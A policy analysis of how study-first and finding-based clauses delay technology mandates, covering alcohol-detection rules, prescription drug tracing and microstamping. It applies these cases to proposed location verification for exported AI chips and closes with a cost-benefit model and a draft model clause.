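NHTSA's main objection is that the technology isn't accurate enough. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA calculates that even a system that was right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually, stopping sober drivers or missing drunk ones. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to that accuracy.

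The agency's range looks too low. An error on 0.1% of 227 billion trips would be 227 million errors, and NHTSA does not show how it reached the smaller number. The kind of error matters as much as the total. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Suppose that a system checks every trip and is right 99.9% of the time for sober and drunk drivers alike:

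- it stops almost all of the 127 million drunk trips and misses about 127,000;
- it also stops about 227 million sober trips;
- nearly two out of every three drivers it stops are therefore sober.

Sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones that even a tiny error rate among them would produce far more false detections than correct ones. The harm from a false detection depends on how the car responds. A mistaken warning light is a nuisance, but a car that will not start could strand someone, and one that stops in a traffic lane could cause a fatal crash. NHTSA is studying these responses but has not decided what level of accuracy it would accept, so sensor makers have no target to design for.

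Campaigners dispute the agency's account. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) states that anti-drunk-driving technology "already exists today". This is partly true, but the existing technology does not yet amount to the product that Congress described. A research programme that NHTSA and the car industry began in 2008 has produced breath sensors, which several states have trialled in government vehicles, but drivers must direct a breath at them. NHTSA found no system in production that measures alcohol passively at the legal limit, and most of the cameras now in cars monitor drivers for drowsiness or inattention.

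Testing is the other obstacle. A standard must be stated in objective terms, so a manufacturer must be able to tell in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but the agency needs to learn how conditions inside a vehicle affect the readings. It cannot study this in production cars because none has a breath or touch sensor for alcohol, and manufacturers have little reason to install one before a rule requires it.

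The objectivity requirement has delayed a major safety rule before. When Chrysler and other carmakers challenged the early airbag standard in 1972, a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require technology still in development, but it sent the standard back because the specification for the crash-test dummy was not objective enough. "Practicable" therefore does not limit NHTSA to equipment already on sale. The agency could in principle set a demanding standard with a distant start date, but it would still need a reliable way to test whether cars meet it.

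### The mandate in 2026

Dingell and Lujan (2025), who champion the provision in Congress, kept up pressure on NHTSA in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, urging its new administrator to implement the provision in full. Opponents have tried to remove it. The House rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You're Too Impaired*. Another effort, listed in uncoveredinvestigates' Substack post *Defining “Impairment”*, is a repeal bill called the No Kill Switches in Cars Act (H.R. 1137). In late October, Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, that NHTSA had still issued no regulations.

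Many drivers seem to have believed otherwise. That summer, social media posts warned that every 2027 car would have a government kill switch. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* corrected the claim. The date probably came from the original timetable, under which a rule issued in November 2024 would have taken effect two to three years later. If NHTSA issues a rule at the end of the extension, carmakers will have until late 2029 or 2030. Meanwhile, supporters have had to defend the mandate against fears of a device that does not exist, and they cannot yet point to any lives the mandate has saved.

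Two years of delay have done less harm than the 12,429 deaths might suggest. A rule would cover only new cars, so its benefits would build up slowly as people replaced old ones, and a rule issued on time in 2024 would barely have begun to apply by now. The harm will grow if the delay lasts into the 2030s. Voluntary programmes could also encourage carmakers to install the technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features against risky driving, such as driving while impaired, in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA may add information about the technology to its own ratings programme.

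### Findings that start a mandate and findings that delay one

| | California, 2007 | California, 2023 | Section 24220, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency must find | No patent restrictions | Viable, then commercially available | To delay: a rule cannot meet the vehicle safety law |
| Effect of the finding | Starts the mandate | Starts the mandate | Delays the rule by up to three years |
| Outcome if the agency is silent | No requirement | No requirement | A missed deadline, but no duty on carmakers |
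| Who must act once the mandate starts | Gunmakers | Dealers | Carmakers, after NHTSA's rule takes effect |

The 2007 law gave an industry worried about unready technology less protection than it seems to. It imposed no requirement unless the department made a finding, but that finding tested the wrong thing, and once the department had made it, no other condition protected manufacturers from the mandate. Section 24220 favours regulation by default, yet any rule has to meet a demanding standard that Congress wrote decades earlier for all vehicle safety equipment.

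Each law would probably have had a different result under the other's test. California officials would have struggled in 2013 to certify that microstamping was practicable and that a laboratory could check it objectively. If NHTSA had only needed to confirm that alcohol sensors were free of patent restrictions, it might well have had to issue a rule by 2024 for sensors that nobody could yet put in a production car.

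The direction of the finding matters more when an agency would rather do nothing. California's department did not have to explain its inaction in 2010, 2011 or 2012. NHTSA has to tell Congress every year what is missing, and its reports have made the accuracy problem public. But this duty has not sped up the work much. According to the 2026 report, the findings from December 2024 have not changed materially, and section 24220 does not give the agency more money or staff when it falls behind.

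A campaign group could also ask a federal court to order NHTSA to act, since road safety rules, unlike export controls, are not exempt from such lawsuits. NHTSA could reply that the extension gives it until November 2027, though it might first have to show that the Secretary had made the required determination.

The Chip Security Act's "feasible" standard is close to California's "viable" standard. The effectiveness test in Huizenga's June 2026 text is closer to the question NHTSA has been trying to answer about drivers, but it does not set an acceptable rate of missed diversions or false alarms. The Secretary would have to choose a rate during the 210-day study or, like NHTSA, leave it undecided.

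## Tracing prescription drugs: ten years of staged deadlines

In November 2013 Congress gave the drug industry ten years to make most packages of prescription medicine electronically traceable from manufacturer to pharmacy. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act set a date for each stage, and no date depended on an agency finding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not enforce the last deadline, 27 November 2023, when it arrived because of doubts that companies were ready. Manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies came under the full requirement during 2025. Small pharmacies are exempt until November 2027, while FDA carries out a study that was due in May 2022.

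The Act is a closer precedent for chip tracking than container scanning, because it follows individual products from owner to owner.

### From batch records to a code on every package

The U.S. Congress set staged deadlines for tracing prescription drugs in *113th Congress Public Law 54*. From 1 January 2015, a company selling a prescription drug had to give the buyer a paper or electronic record of what was in the shipment and who had owned it since it left the manufacturer. Companies could deal only with licensed or registered partners, and they had to quarantine suspicious stock. The records identified drugs by lot, or production batch. A record could show that 500 bottles from one lot had gone to a certain wholesaler, but a buyer couldn't use it to tell a genuine bottle from a fake with the same lot number.

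In the second stage, manufacturers had to print on each package a barcode containing the drug's code, a unique serial number, the lot and the expiry date. In the third stage, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record that lists the serial number of every package in the shipment. Companies must also be able to check a code against the manufacturer's records and help investigators trace who has owned a package.

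The Act lets wholesalers scan the code on a sealed case and infer its contents from the manufacturer's data instead of opening every case. But if the manufacturer packs a bottle that isn't in that data, the wholesaler may not find out until it opens the case to fill a pharmacy's order. Someone then has to correct the record before the bottle can move on.

FDA postponed every stage.

| Stage | Date in the Act | What FDA did |
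|---|---|---|
| Records by lot, on paper or electronic | 1 January 2015 | Announced a delay in enforcement in December 2014 |
| Code on every package | 27 November 2017 | Allowed manufacturers another year |
| Electronic tracing of every package: manufacturers | 27 November 2023 | Delayed until 27 May 2025 |
| The same: wholesalers | 27 November 2023 | Delayed until 27 August 2025 |
| The same: larger pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | Delayed until 27 November 2025 |
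| The same: small pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | Exempted until 27 November 2027 |

Pink Sheet's *As Supply Chain Partners Ramp Up For November DSCSA Deadline* traces the pattern back to the first two delays.

The Act also contains a sunset clause, which ends early requirements on the date later ones are due to replace them. The duty to pass on a drug's full ownership history expired on 27 November 2023, but for at least 18 months afterwards FDA did not enforce companies' new duty to help reconstruct that history through an electronic system. During that time, an investigator tracing a drug might have had to ask each owner in turn. Congress could have avoided this gap by making the old duty expire when FDA began enforcing the new one.

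### Pilots that could not move the date

Congress ordered FDA to run at least one pilot project and hold at least five public meetings. The meetings had to address whether package-level tracing was "feasible, cost effective, and needed to protect the public health". Congress stated in the Act that the pilots and meetings are not a condition for the final stage or a reason to delay it, whereas a study-first provision would have delayed the mandate until that question was answered.

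Most of the drug-tracing requirements also bound companies directly, without any further rule from FDA, so the agency could not have stalled tracing by failing to run its pilots. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, places its duty on the Commerce Secretary.

FDA did take its time. According to FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Pilot Project Program Final Program Report* (2023), the projects began in May 2019, more than five years after the Act passed, and finished by June 2020. FDA chose 20 of 38 proposals, and the participants ran and paid for them. Their subjects varied widely:

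- Cardinal Health, a wholesaler, studied errors in the data that companies exchange and ways to handle them.
- GS1 US, a standards body, tested whether scanners could read the barcodes.
- IBM, KPMG, Merck and Walmart tried sharing records through a blockchain, a ledger that several companies hold jointly.
- UCLA Health followed drugs inside a hospital system, up to the point where staff gave them to patients.
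- Providence Health Technologies looked at small pharmacies, including how much they knew about the law.
- PriMed examined the difficulties of secondary wholesalers, and Sanofi had a contract manufacturer check codes on its behalf.

The participants found that companies needed common definitions, accurate product data, and procedures for shipments that did not match their records, and that connecting suppliers and customers took time. FDA warned of problems in scaling up and of extra costs for small companies. These were largely the problems that held up the law in 2023 and 2024, so the pilots were useful for identifying obstacles early.

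The projects were weaker as a test of readiness. FDA set no error rate that would count as failure, and some projects simulated the trading partners. The agency checked the final reports for "gross errors" in how participants described the law, but it did not verify their results. Sixteen teams presented their work in December 2020, early enough for others to learn from it, though FDA did not publish its own summary until May 2023. The Act required FDA to consider the results when writing guidance, but the deadline stayed the same.

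### The study of small pharmacies

The Act ordered a separate assessment of pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees. FDA had to hire an independent consulting firm to find out whether the equipment was readily accessible to them, whether it was prohibitively expensive, and whether it would fit into their business. The assessment was due 18 months before the final deadline, and FDA had to consider it when deciding whether small businesses needed more time or a waiver.

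The design was sensible, but the timetable was badly drafted. The consultants' work had a fixed due date of May 2022, but FDA had 18 months after issuing its final guidance on tracing to sign the contract. FDA drafted its data standard in November 2014 and still had not finished it when Regulatory Focus' *Pharma trading partners have significant work ahead* reported on a survey from late 2021. If FDA had finished all the guidance on 1 January 2022, it could have waited until July 2023 to hire the consultants, more than a year after their work was due.

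In practice it took much longer. In June 2024 FDA exempted small pharmacies until November 2026. On 6 August 2026 it extended the exemption by a year and opened the assessment survey, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) from NCPA, the independent pharmacists' association. FDA had published no findings by early December 2026.

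FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the unfinished assessment as a reason for the longer exemption. FDA has therefore created something like a study-first provision for small pharmacies, although Congress never made their deadline wait for the study. FDA may need to extend the exemption again. It has 180 days after receiving the assessment to hold a public meeting, so it would need the assessment by 31 May 2027 to have all of that time before the exemption ends.

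The survey will probably measure costs better than it predicts compliance. Participation was voluntary, and the pharmacies that answered may be better organised, or more worried, than the rest.

### Readiness before and after the deadline

Most of the readiness figures come from the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), which represents wholesalers. Its members depend on manufacturers for data and have an interest in pointing out manufacturers' failings. The samples were also small. The late-2021 survey went to 40 manufacturers and 16 distributors.

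A year before the deadline, 32% of manufacturers were sending wholesalers at least some package-level data, and 62% of distributors could process it, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *HDA Annual DSCSA Readiness Survey Shows Progress but Gaps Remain* (2022). Yet three-quarters of manufacturers expected to send all the required data on time (HDA, 2022). By the end of 2022, companies had completed or started only 56% of the planned connections between manufacturers and distributors.

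Earlier postponements were partly to blame. In October 2020 FDA had put off some of the duties on wholesalers and pharmacies for three years. The following year HDA complained, in comments quoted by Regulatory Focus (2021), that some companies had concluded they could "take their foot off the gas". In another HDA survey, described by Healthcare Packaging, 43% of manufacturers blamed delays caused by past or expected leniency, the most common obstacle. This is unusually direct evidence that postponing one stage can slow preparation for the next.

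HDA (2023) asked FDA in May not to suspend enforcement for everyone, but in August the agency promised not to enforce the tracing requirements against any company for a year. FDA's *DSCSA compliance policies establish 1-year stabilization period for implementing electronic systems* (2023) explains that the agency wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of medicines. Companies that had done little to prepare received the same relief as those that had spent heavily to meet the deadline.

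The year was not enough. In July 2024 the chain pharmacies' association passed on anecdotal reports that manufacturers were sending accurate, complete data for only 25% to 50% of the products pharmacies received, according to Regulatory Focus' *Industry seeks phased-in approach*. By August HDA was also asking for more time. In its *Summary of Stakeholder Listening Sessions* (2024), the Partnership for DSCSA Governance (PDG), an industry body, judged progress "inadequate to achieve stabilization" by November.

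FDA officials had resisted another delay, but they relented on 9 October, seven weeks before the deadline. The new relief was more selective. Under FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (2024), a company qualified only if it had connected its systems with those of its immediate trading partners or could document its efforts to do so. The exemptions ended in the order in which data moves through the supply chain, first for manufacturers, three months later for wholesalers and three months after that for larger pharmacies.

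The data improved quickly. HDA estimated that missing or inaccurate data put 25% of products at risk of disruption in September 2024 and 9% in February 2025 (Bioprocess Online, 2025). By early June, the median accuracy of data on individual packages was 98.5%. Most wholesalers met their August deadline (Eglovitch, 2025), and manufacturers had largely met theirs in May.

Even an accuracy of 98.5% leaves many errors. Cencora, one of the largest wholesalers, delivers 5 million products a day. At the median error rate of 1.5%, 75,000 of them would have faulty data. PDG's *Public Meeting Summary* (2024) records repeated statements that perfect accuracy is unattainable, even in the long term. A tracing law therefore has to allow permanently for mismatches caused by honest mistakes.

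HDA's president credited the extra time for the improvement. He represents companies that had asked for that time, but the figures are consistent with his view. It's harder to tell how much the design of the 2024 exemptions contributed, because companies had also gained another year of practice and may have believed the new dates more than the old ones.

### What the stages achieved

The early stages put codes on packages, which electronic tracing requires. They also gave FDA rules to enforce while the later stages were delayed. In April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled products without the required code and could not show that it had bought only from authorised partners. Small pharmacies must still obey these older rules during their exemption.

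But the Act left the hardest work until the last deadline. Printing a barcode is largely a job for one manufacturer, whereas electronic tracing requires thousands of companies to exchange matching records at the same time. The Act did not require them to practise this earlier on a limited range of drugs, or only between manufacturers and wholesalers. Many could keep using paper until the final stage. FDA added the missing steps only in 2024, after the original deadline had passed.

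Evidence led FDA to delay the later deadlines in practice by withholding enforcement and granting exemptions. The Act set no threshold for extending a deadline, so companies had to guess whether FDA would enforce the dates. FDA also didn't require companies to notify it when they used the 2024 exemptions, and much of its evidence of progress came from the industry's own surveys.

The surveys measure whether records are accurate, not whether tracing keeps counterfeit drugs away from patients. A requirement aimed more directly at counterfeits is that wholesalers check the code on a returned package before reselling it, because fakes can enter the legitimate supply through returns. FDA repeatedly postponed this requirement, finally until August 2025, so the Act's first decade produced little evidence about it.

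### Why chips are a different case

HDA (2024), which represents drug wholesalers, told FDA that its members had long supported the Act and had invested years of work and millions of dollars in it. National companies also had a reason to prefer the Act because it replaced a patchwork of state tracing rules, as Healthcare Packaging's *DQSA would replace the patchwork* noted at the time. By contrast, the chip industry's main association opposes a mandate. But the drug industry missed its deadline even though it supported the law, so resistance can't be the only reason that tracing systems run late.

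Chip tracking should need fewer connections than drug tracing, because a landmark server can check a chip without exchanging records with every company that has owned it. The drug law's ten years are therefore a poor guide to how long a chip mandate would take.

The drug rules also apply within one country, where state or federal authorities license or register the companies that handle the product. BIS would have to follow chips through resellers and data centres abroad.

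The biggest difference is that chip smugglers would study the checks and try to defeat them, so the 98.5% accuracy rate among cooperative drug companies is a poor guide to how often smugglers would succeed. Most of the drug system's failures were innocent, such as a missing file or a wrong serial number, and nobody was looking for a way around each correction. Drug counterfeiters can often avoid the system altogether. When discussing fake weight-loss pills in *Q&A* (Robinson, 2026), Matt Sample of Cencora distinguished weaknesses in the authorised supply chain from drugs sold outside it. Tracing cannot stop a patient from buying such a pill on an unlicensed website. A smuggled chip usually starts in the legitimate supply chain, so BIS would at least have a recorded buyer to question when the chip stopped responding.

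## What the cases share, where they differ and how a stronger clause would read

Chip tracking differs from container scanning, microstamping, alcohol sensors and drug tracing, but the same five questions apply to all the laws and bills that cover them.

| Law or bill | What binds, and when | Who makes the finding, and by what standard | Does a negative finding stop it? | Default outcome | Who can enforce the study |
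|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 to March 2026 | Commerce must require checks within 180 days, later one year | No finding needed; techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" | No study precedes the main mandate | Rule still due, but exporters owe nothing until Commerce acts | Mainly Congress |
| Chip Security Act, 28 June 2026 draft | Commerce must report by day 210 and require checks within a year | Commerce; effective, feasible and cost-effective | Probably, but the wording is unclear | Unclear; in practice, nothing until Commerce acts | Congress; courts mostly excluded |
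| AI OVERWATCH Act, 2026 drafts | Ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, with no end date | Commerce and an interagency committee; no harm to national security | No; the ban stays | The ban continues | Nobody; the strategy has no due date |
| Export Administration Act, 1979 | Export controls, until a set expiry date | No finding needed for renewal | No finding to make | The Act lapses; presidents continued its controls | No study to enforce |
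| SAFE Port Act, 2006 | Scanning at all ports, once the system is ready | Homeland Security; six conditions | Yes | No scanning beyond the pilot | Mainly Congress |
| 9/11 Commission Act, 2007 | Scanning of every container from July 2012 | Homeland Security; any two of six obstacles | Delays it by two years at a time | Unscanned containers may not enter | Mainly Congress |
| California microstamping, 2007 | New pistol models, once the state certifies | State justice department; no patent restrictions | Yes, but only on patents | No requirement | No date to enforce |
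| California microstamping, 2023 | Dealers, from 2028 | Same department; viable, then commercially available | Yes | No requirement | State legislature, possibly courts |
| Section 24220 (alcohol detection), 2021 | NHTSA must issue a rule by November 2024 | NHTSA; practicable and objective | Delays it by up to three years | A missed deadline; no duty on carmakers | Congress and federal courts |
| Drug Supply Chain Security Act, 2013 | Companies, on dates up to November 2023 | FDA pilots with no pass mark; consultants for small pharmacies | No, though FDA may grant relief | Companies must comply on schedule | Congress, possibly courts |

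The cases differ most in who has to act. The container and drug laws set a deadline for companies, so officials had to postpone it or let it disrupt trade and medicine supplies. Section 24220 and every version of the Chip Security Act set the deadline for an agency instead. Exporters are therefore fairly safe from a premature mandate if the Commerce Department moves slowly, but not if it rushes.

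### When a bad result changes the law

A study gives reliable protection only if a negative result changes the legal duty. The drug pilots found problems but could not change the deadline. FDA and the Department of Homeland Security later used such evidence to justify delays. A study with no legal force can therefore still help if an official has the power to postpone the deadline and chooses to do so, but companies cannot rely on that choice when they plan.

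A link between the study and the duty is not enough either. California's 2007 law had one, but the department was checking patents.

Congress has standard wording for making one action wait for another. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) notes that some laws permit an action, such as waiving sanctions or moving money between programmes, only after Congress has received a report or notice. A chip bill could use the same wording to delay a tracking rule until Congress receives a report, but the 28 June draft does not.

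### What a waiver leaves behind

Repeated postponement, like a waiver, can prevent harm while leaving the mandate in place. *Compelling Compliance* (2024) describes an extreme case, the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for the IDs people use to board aircraft. Agencies scheduled enforcement for May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline. Enforcing REAL ID, like enforcing the container law, risked a result that no official wanted, in this case large numbers of stranded passengers.

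But a waiver prevents harm only if its grounds cover the problem and the official wants to use it. The waiver in the 28 June draft covers foreign competition but not a check that keeps failing.

### Missed deadlines and missing reports

American agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets for their rules. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, compared nearly 2,700 deadlines from 1995 to 2014 with the dates agencies acted. Agencies met between 46% and 51% of them, depending on which deadlines are counted. The dates come from the agencies' own entries in the government's regulatory agenda, so the figures are approximate.

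Late rules arrive an average of 386 days after their deadlines, or 508 days for significant actions, according to research cited by Wu (2025) in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*. These averages exclude actions that agencies never finished. If the president signed the June chip text on 1 January 2027 and Commerce missed its deadline by the average of 386 days, the final rule would arrive on 21 January 2029, the day after the current president's term ends. The text also allows only 95 days between the proposed and final rules, a step that takes 500 to 600 days on average, according to research that Atherley cites.

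Deadlines speed up rulemaking by around 100 days on average, according to the research in Wu's article. The choice between "shall" and "may" matters too. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) examined 390 laws, passed between 1947 and 1987, that gave the Interior Department power to make rules. Laws that required a rule led to at least one 63% of the time, compared with 36% for laws that only permitted rules. The data are old and cover one department, but they are a warning about the Chip Security Act, whose drafters changed "shall" to "may" for enhanced mechanisms and made the reporting of failed checks optional.

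Courts can order a late agency to act, but as Wu explains, they will not usually write the rule for it, and they may give more time to an agency that has tried in good faith. Agencies take these orders more seriously than Congress's deadlines. Atherley found that they met nearly 80% of court-set deadlines. This remedy is mostly unavailable for export controls. Wu's proposal to reward punctual agencies with lighter judicial review also suits export controls poorly, because BIS already has lighter review whether or not it is punctual.

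A law can instead include a hammer provision, which specifies what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Wu gives two examples that work differently. A 1984 law banned the disposal of certain hazardous wastes on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency acted in time, which gave waste companies a reason to want the agency to finish. A 1990 law made FDA's proposed food-labelling rules final if FDA took more than 24 months. In a chip bill, the second kind of hammer would defeat the purpose of a study-first provision, because an untested proposal would become law if the agency missed its deadline.

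So the default outcome usually matters more than the deadline, as long as people believe officials will let it happen. When the default was to close American ports to unscanned cargo, nobody believed officials would allow it. A milder default, such as more frequent inspections, would be easier to believe.

Late studies are also easy to overlook. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that no comprehensive system tracked whether reports to Congress arrived on time. A newer law, the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, requires agencies to put their reports in one public collection, which began taking deposits in October 2023. *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026) counted 3,297 reporting duties on the House Clerk's list and 1,057 filings in the collection. These counts can differ even when no report is missing,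 because one duty can produce several reports or none yet, and an agency may have sent a report to a committee without depositing it. The list and the collection also share no reference number, so a committee waiting for a chip study could not rely on them to show that the study was overdue.

### BIS's money and its record

BIS would have to run the chip study on an unstable budget. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had provided for the bureau, which senators said was 10.5% of its total funding, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A year later the administration proposed an increase of $215 million. BIS would need time to hire and train staff with any new money, but the 210 days would start on the day of enactment.

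BIS was already short of time for routine work. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BIS had extended the deadline for chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied places to apply for approved status, because it needed longer to process applications. BIS published the change on 9 April, four days before the old deadline, and set the new one for 31 December. The designers kept their existing status, which they could otherwise have lost because of BIS's backlog.

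Companies complain about export licences as well. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of firms facing long delays said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so its members have good reason to publicise lost orders. The June text depends on companies and specialists telling the Commerce Department what works. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observes that the department is putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with industry, which is a further problem for the study.

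The closest precedent in the bureau's history is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, so that Commerce could control their export. BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology in November 2018, but did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020. By mid-2021 it had controlled some emerging technologies, mostly ones that allied governments had also agreed to control, but had identified no foundational ones. Staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised Commerce for failing to carry out its duty under the act. In May 2022 BIS announced that it would stop sorting technologies into the two groups.

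Five months later, BIS used its general powers to impose sweeping controls on AI chips, so it could act on a hard technical subject when the administration wanted it to. The 2018 duty had no completion date and no consequence if BIS identified nothing. It was also much vaguer than testing one method of location verification, so BIS's record on it is better evidence of how the agency treats open-ended studies than of its technical ability.

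### Who should do the study

The cases support only a weaker version of the rule that a body should not judge a technology if it stands to gain or lose by the result. NHTSA has been frank with Congress about the faults of alcohol-detection sensors, even though it would have to write the standard for them itself. FDA had to hire independent consultants to study small pharmacies, and that assessment is more than four years overdue. NIST had no stake in microstamping, but it reviewed other people's experiments and ran none of its own. An independent assessor still needs a demanding standard, a deadline and money for tests.

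Commerce has more at stake than most assessors. The June text, posted on the House Rules Committee's website, requires it to judge tracking mechanisms and, in the same assessment, to "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation" of them. So officials would be planning for adoption before they knew whether the mechanisms worked.

The Commerce Department also faces pressure in the other direction. In November CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported allegations by former officials that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A department facing such allegations may not welcome a careful count of missing chips. Giving the count to NIST would be of limited help, because NIST's director answers to the same Secretary.

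The chip designers have the best data but also the most to lose, so an assessor should have the power to see their test results instead of relying on what the designers choose to say about them.

### Weighing delay against failure

Whether a study is worth its delay depends on how likely the technology is to fail and how much damage each mistake would do. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that:

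- timed signals have a 70% chance of working at scale;
- if they work, they prevent $1 billion of harm from smuggling each year;
- if they fail, a mandate costs $4 billion before Congress repeals it, through security flaws, lost sales and risky exports that officials approved because they trusted the check;
- a study takes one year, costs $50 million and always gives the right answer.

Waiting a year gives up a 70% chance of preventing $1 billion of harm, which is worth $700 million on average. The study costs another $50 million, for a total of $750 million. In return, it avoids a 30% chance of losing $4 billion, which is worth $1.2 billion on average. Studying first is therefore better by an average of $450 million.

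In symbols, let *p* be the probability that the technology works, *H* the yearly harm it would prevent, *F* the cost of a failed mandate and *S* the cost of the study. A perfect one-year study is worth its delay when:

(1 − *p*) × *F* > *p* × *H* + *S*

With these figures, the two sides are equal when *p* is 79%. Someone more confident than that in timed signals should want the mandate now. The answer also depends on the other assumptions.

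| Change to the example | Cost of failure avoided | Cost of waiting and studying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,200m | $750m | Study first, by $450m |
| Signals have a 90% chance of working | $400m | $950m | Mandate now, by $550m |
| Smuggling does twice as much harm | $1,200m | $1,450m | Mandate now, by $250m |
| The study takes two years | $1,200m | $1,450m | Mandate now, by $250m |
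| The study detects only half of failures | $600m | $750m | Mandate now, by $150m |
| Audits already prevent half of the harm | $1,200m | $400m | Study first, by $800m |

People who expect AI to advance very quickly are in effect arguing for the third row, since each smuggled chip would matter more if they are right. An agency with an average record of meeting deadlines would produce the result in the fourth row. The fifth row could easily describe an assessment based on documents and meetings, which the June text allows. A study-first provision can therefore be worse than an immediate mandate if the study is slow or shallow.

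The cost of failure is the hardest figure to estimate. An estimate of $4 billion would be far too high for a fault that engineers could fix with a software update, and an immediate mandate would be better if the cost were $2 billion. But $4 billion might be too low if failure meant years of chips reaching China with official approval.

The last row suggests a way to reduce the drawbacks of waiting. Inspectors can already read serial numbers, so a law can require audits immediately and delay only the less proven method until it has been studied.

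### A model clause

The illustrative clause below applies that idea but leaves out definitions and penalties. "Listed countries" are those where BIS considers the risk of diversion high.

> **Location verification for exported AI chips**
>
> (a) *Audits.* Starting 180 days after enactment, exporters of covered chips to listed countries shall record each chip's location and pay for one unannounced audit of a random sample of chips at every site each year.
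>
> (b) *Assessor.* The Secretary of Energy shall appoint a national laboratory to test timed signals. Nobody with a financial interest in the result may take part in the assessment. Chip designers shall give the laboratory the technical information it needs.
>
> (c) *Pilot.* Within 120 days of enactment, the laboratory shall begin a six-month trial on at least 20,000 chips, at 50 or more sites that it chooses, in at least four listed countries.
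>
> (d) *Standard.* Timed signals pass if:
>
> (1) each month, no more than one in 1,000 correctly located chips still fails the check after ten days for repairs;
>
> (2) the system detects, within 14 days, at least 90% of 200 staged diversions, half of them disguised; and
>
> (3) every serious security flaw the laboratory finds has been repaired.
>
> (e) *Result.* The laboratory shall publish its report within one year of enactment. If timed signals pass, exporters to listed countries shall use them starting 180 days after the report. Otherwise, nobody may require them, under this or any other law, until they pass a new trial.
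>
> (f) *Default outcome.* If the report is late, then until the laboratory publishes it, audits are quarterly and nobody may require timed signals.
>
> (g) *Enforcement.* A person harmed by a breach of this section may ask a federal court to enforce it, despite section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act.
>
> (h) *Expiry.* This section expires five years after enactment unless Congress renews it. If it expires, nobody may require timed signals under any other law. Six months before the expiry date, the laboratory shall report to Congress on diversions caught, false alarms and costs.

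### Objections from both sides

People who want speed could fairly object that the test standard is too strict, since a check that caught half of all diversions would still give BIS leads it lacks today. That is a good argument for a lower detection mark, but not for accepting more false alarms, because each one takes up an investigator's time. On a fleet of 500,000 chips, one failure in 1,000 already means 500 unexplained cases a month. Opponents of a mandate would say that laboratory staff who stage diversions for six months are no match for smugglers with years to practise, so a pass could create false confidence. They are right, and no trial can fully remove this problem, but the final report at least has to show what happened in real use.

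Both camps would object to the choice of assessor. Appointing a laboratory and agreeing a contract takes time, and advocates of speed would see a second department as another place where the work could stall. Opponents could point out that national laboratories buy large numbers of AI chips and depend on government money, so they are not free of outside pressure. Even so, a laboratory is further removed from the export licensing dispute than Commerce is, and it can run the attacks itself.

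Supporters of a quick mandate might also fear that the pilot would show smugglers how the system works before it becomes compulsory. Opponents would reply that 20,000 chips are very few compared with the tens of millions of chips and servers the trade associations have in mind. The number of sites matters more than the number of chips. Chips in one data centre share a network and tend to fail together, so a trial of all 20,000 in one building would mostly measure that building's internet connection. Fifty sites are enough to reveal common problems but could miss rare ones. With 200 staged diversions, a measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

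Advocates of speed could fairly object that the default outcome gives any company that prefers quarterly audits to permanent tracking a reason to obstruct the laboratory. Congress could penalise companies that withhold information. Exporters would complain, correctly, that the clause burdens them for a delay they may not have caused. But the burden also gives them a reason to want the report finished, and a concrete cost to show a judge if they sue under (g).

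The expiry date leaves about three and a half years in which timed signals could be compulsory. Supporters of a lasting system would say this is too short to justify much investment, and that smugglers might wait until it ends. Opponents would doubt that the date means much, since Congress could renew the section in a defence bill that few members have read. No one would be required to read the final report either. But if Congress did nothing, the tracking requirement would end, because subsection (h) also bars Commerce from using its other powers to continue it.
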